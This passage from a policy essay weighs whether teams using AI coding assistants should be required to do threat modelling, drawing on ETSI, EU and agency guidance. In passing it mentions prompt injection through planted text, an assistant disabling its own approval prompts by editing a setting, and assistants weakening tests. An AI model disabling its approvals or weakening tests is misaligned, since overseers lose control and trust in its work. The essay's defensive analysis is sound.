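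Under that principle, operators "shall" analyse threats and manage security risks, while threat modelling "should" include regular reviews. "Shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation, but even the requirements bind only those who choose to adopt the code. Under a more specific provision, organisations "shall" carry out threat modelling and risk management whenever a new or changed setting creates security risks, as turning on auto-approval clearly would.

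The European standards body ETSI adopted almost the same wording on 8 December 2025, and national bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it. The Estonian catalogue entry, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no directive or regulation behind it, which suggests that this European standard is not a legal requirement.

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) names three attacks that threat modelling should address: poisoning the training data, reconstructing that data from a model's output, and finding out whether a particular record was in it. These examples are more relevant to companies that train models than to the booking team, because a team that only calls a vendor's model can do little about any of them. The list omits prompt injection, although the introduction mentions it, so a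 team could work through all three examples without considering a malicious comment in a cloned library.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has been in force since 10 December 2024, according to *The Cyber Resilience Act*, an independent guide at cyberresilienceact.eu. The duty to assess risks starts when the law begins to apply, which is on 11 December 2027 according to the encyclopaedia article *Cyber Resilience Act*.

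Manufacturers will have to assess the cybersecurity risks of each product and use the results from planning through to maintenance. They must document the assessment and update it as appropriate while they support the product, normally for at least five years. Springlex's *Article 13 Obligations of manufacturers*, an unofficial copy with the definitions inserted, shows that the law defines risk as a combination of likelihood and the size of the loss. The booking team scored its threats in a similar way.

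Under the article on manufacturers' duties, the assessment has to consider a product's intended purpose, its reasonably foreseeable use and its conditions of use, such as the operational environment or the assets to be protected. This covers much of what a threat model contains, although the article doesn't use that term.

A company that sells a coding assistant in the EU would probably have to assess it this way. The operational environment would be a developer's computer, and the assets would include the keys on it. A company that uses an assistant to write other software has to assess the software it sells. A backdoor the assistant might leave in the product plausibly belongs in that assessment. The theft of a developer's personal cloud login probably doesn't, unless a thief could use the login to alter the product.

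### Advice on AI agents

In May 2026, agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the UK published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026; announced in CISA, 2026). The guidance recommends "realistic threat modelling" when an organisation plans to deploy an AI agent, using current lists of threats such as OWASP's and MITRE ATLAS. Of these documents, it comes closest to describing what the booking team did.

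The agencies also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. Running an assistant under a developer's full account goes against that advice. A company that followed all of it would have to reduce the assistant's access, whatever the results of its threat modelling.

### The case for a mandate

Vendors choose the defaults, and many developers never change them. Claude Code's sandbox is off until the developer turns it on, and VS Code's allows all network access even when it is on. A careful threat model by the vendor could protect everyone who keeps the defaults, whereas requiring one from each customer would have thousands of small teams analysing the same product.

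The people harmed also often have no say in the precautions. In the attack on the Amazon Q extension, Amazon controlled the overly broad access token that let the attacker in, while the extension's users carried much of the risk. This is a good argument for making threat modelling a legal duty and for extending that duty to the build environment, since an assessment of the extension alone could easily have missed the token.

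Vendors also disagree about what their products should defend against, as their replies to Wiz's report on misleading edit prompts showed. Requiring a threat model wouldn't settle who was right, since a vendor can write a narrow one. The EU's wording about "reasonably foreseeable use" goes further, because a regulator could ask how a vendor had accounted for developers approving things without reading them. Such approvals are foreseeable, as Anthropic's own experiment with paid testers suggests.

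### The case against

Microsoft already requires threat modelling from all its development teams, which should include those behind VS Code and Copilot, and its case illustrates the main objection to a mandate. Copilot could still turn off its own approval prompts by editing a project setting, a flaw that Rehberger thought threat modelling should easily catch. Outsiders can't tell whether the team's threat model missed the danger, listed it and accepted it, or was out of date. The case shows that a product can have a fairly obvious flaw even when threat modelling is compulsory, but it doesn't prove that the rule is useless, since nobody knows how many other flaws it prevented.

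An inspector can easily check that a threat model document exists, but judging whether it is any good takes nearly as much skill as writing it. For example, the booking team's threat model includes a control against invented packages. That control depends on a list nobody has written yet, but the threat looks as well covered in the document as the others.

People with the right skills are also scarce. Booth and colleagues write their framework so that non-experts can read it, but say that putting it into practice requires expertise. The framework's examples, as listed by myctrl.tools, include training the development team or bringing in an expert on risk modelling, and a team of five may not be able to afford either. The UK government has found that boards and senior leaders often struggle with cyber security because they lack understanding, training or time. When it consulted on the AI code,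 80% of respondents supported its overall approach, but its *Government Response on Cyber Security for AI* records repeated requests for more detail on how to implement it.

The EU's Act deals with this partly by telling member states to promote cybersecurity skills, which will take years. AI tools may help sooner. The Australian Signals Directorate describes an OpenAI system built on Codex that makes threat modelling part of ordinary software development. Such a tool could produce a useful first draft, but STRIDE-GPT's gaps suggest someone still has to check it. Text planted in a project can also mislead a tool that reads it, as the AI Now Institute showed with security checks.

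Finally, the products change quickly. In the summer of 2026, VS Code replaced its trust dialog with a banner and Anthropic made auto mode the default on several plans, so a threat model reviewed every January would have been wrong by August. ETSI's rule about new settings avoids this problem, but an editor has thousands of settings and a team can't meet to discuss each one. The six agencies describe the relevant standards as immature. A law that fixed a detailed method now could oblige teams to keep analysing poisoned training data long after people agreed that other threats mattered more.

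These objections are stronger against requiring threat modelling from every team than against requiring it from vendors. A company that sells an assistant to millions of developers can afford specialists, and it knows about changes to the assistant's defaults before anyone else does.

### Evidence on benefits and costs

Microsoft claims, based on its own assessment, that its lifecycle leads to fewer and less severe vulnerabilities at a lower development cost. The assessment covers the whole process, including staff training and the checks before release, so it doesn't isolate the effect of threat modelling.

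The tests by Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues and by Aviv and colleagues isolate threat modelling, but they measure how many known threats a method finds. Neither study followed what happened afterwards, so they can't show whether teams with a threat model suffer less harm than teams without one.

*Integration of SSDLC into Project Development Process* (gelassen, 2026) describes completing a risk assessment and a threat model in about a week, and starting a security design review in the same week. This is one practitioner's experience with one project. A vendor could easily spare a week of work, but for the booking team it would take a fifth of one person's time for five weeks, time that could otherwise go to features customers have asked for.

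Booth and colleagues state as a general principle that addressing security early costs less than fixing problems later. This is plausible for the booking team's build server, where one badly chosen credential could affect every release. It is less convincing for an assistant's settings, which a developer can change in a minute at any stage.

A good test of a mandate would compare similar teams using the same assistant, with and without a required threat model, and count the leaked keys, deleted files and weakened tests over a year. The EU's Act may supply related data. Manufacturers will have 24 hours to report a vulnerability after learning that attackers are actively exploiting it. Every two years, the EU's cyber security agency must submit a report on trends to an EU cooperation group. If the agency publishes those reports, they could show how often attackers exploit flaws in coding assistants,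 but not whether threat models would have prevented the attacks.

### Between a mandate and nothing

One compromise is to require a threat model only before a team takes a particular step. For example, a company could let anyone use an assistant in a sandbox without credentials, but ask for a one-page threat model before the assistant gets production access. The six agencies similarly advise increasing an agent's access and independence in phases, and reducing both after failures.

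Auto-approval is a worse trigger for mandatory threat modelling than it used to be, because Claude Code now starts in auto mode. A rule requiring a threat model before auto-approval would apply to most new users on their first day, and they would probably ignore it. Access to production systems or customer data changes less often and is easier for an administrator to control. But a rule based on access would not cover harm that passes through the code. An assistant with no production access can still weaken a test. This was the booking team's largest risk once it had a sandbox, so the team would still need its rule about reviewing tests.

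Teams could also share a template. Many have roughly the same set-up as the booking team, with one assistant per laptop, a code-hosting site and a build server. An expert could draw the diagram and list the common threats once, and each team would then mark where its own set-up differs. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* advises labelling each arrow with the type of data and the protocol it uses, and a template could already include most of those labels. This would answer the requests made in the UK consultation for more detailed guidance.

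A shared template would give every team the same blind spots. If its author forgot about weakened tests, hundreds of teams would too. People may also fill it in without thinking. SAFECode recommends validating the defences that come out of a threat model, so a template should include a few tests that a team has to run and can't pass by copying someone else's answers, such as trying to read a fake key from inside the sandbox.

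Vendors could also publish their threat models. ETSI's standard already requires the makers of an AI system to tell the organisations that run it about any threat they can't resolve, and requires those organisations to tell their users. The notice should describe the risk, its potential impact and what to do about it. In a published threat model for Claude Code, one entry might explain that the program loads later changes to a trusted folder's configuration without asking again, so developers should check those changes after each pull. Anthropic has already taken this position in reply to a report from Mindgard, but a developer choosing between products shouldn't have to find it there.

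The EU's Act doesn't require vendors to publish their risk assessment. It goes into technical documentation that authorities can request, while users get instructions for secure installation and use. A vendor might object that publishing the assessment would help attackers find weaknesses. That is a fair reason to withhold details of a flaw until it is fixed, but a poor reason to hide a limit the vendor doesn't plan to change, especially when security companies have already published working attacks.

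Of the three compromises, publication seems to offer the most benefit for the least work, because vendors that sell in the EU will have to write most of the material by December 2027 anyway. Publication wouldn't stop a vendor from accepting a risk that its users dislike. But the booking team could read the list before choosing an assistant, copy the unresolved threats into its own model, and spend its limited time on those.
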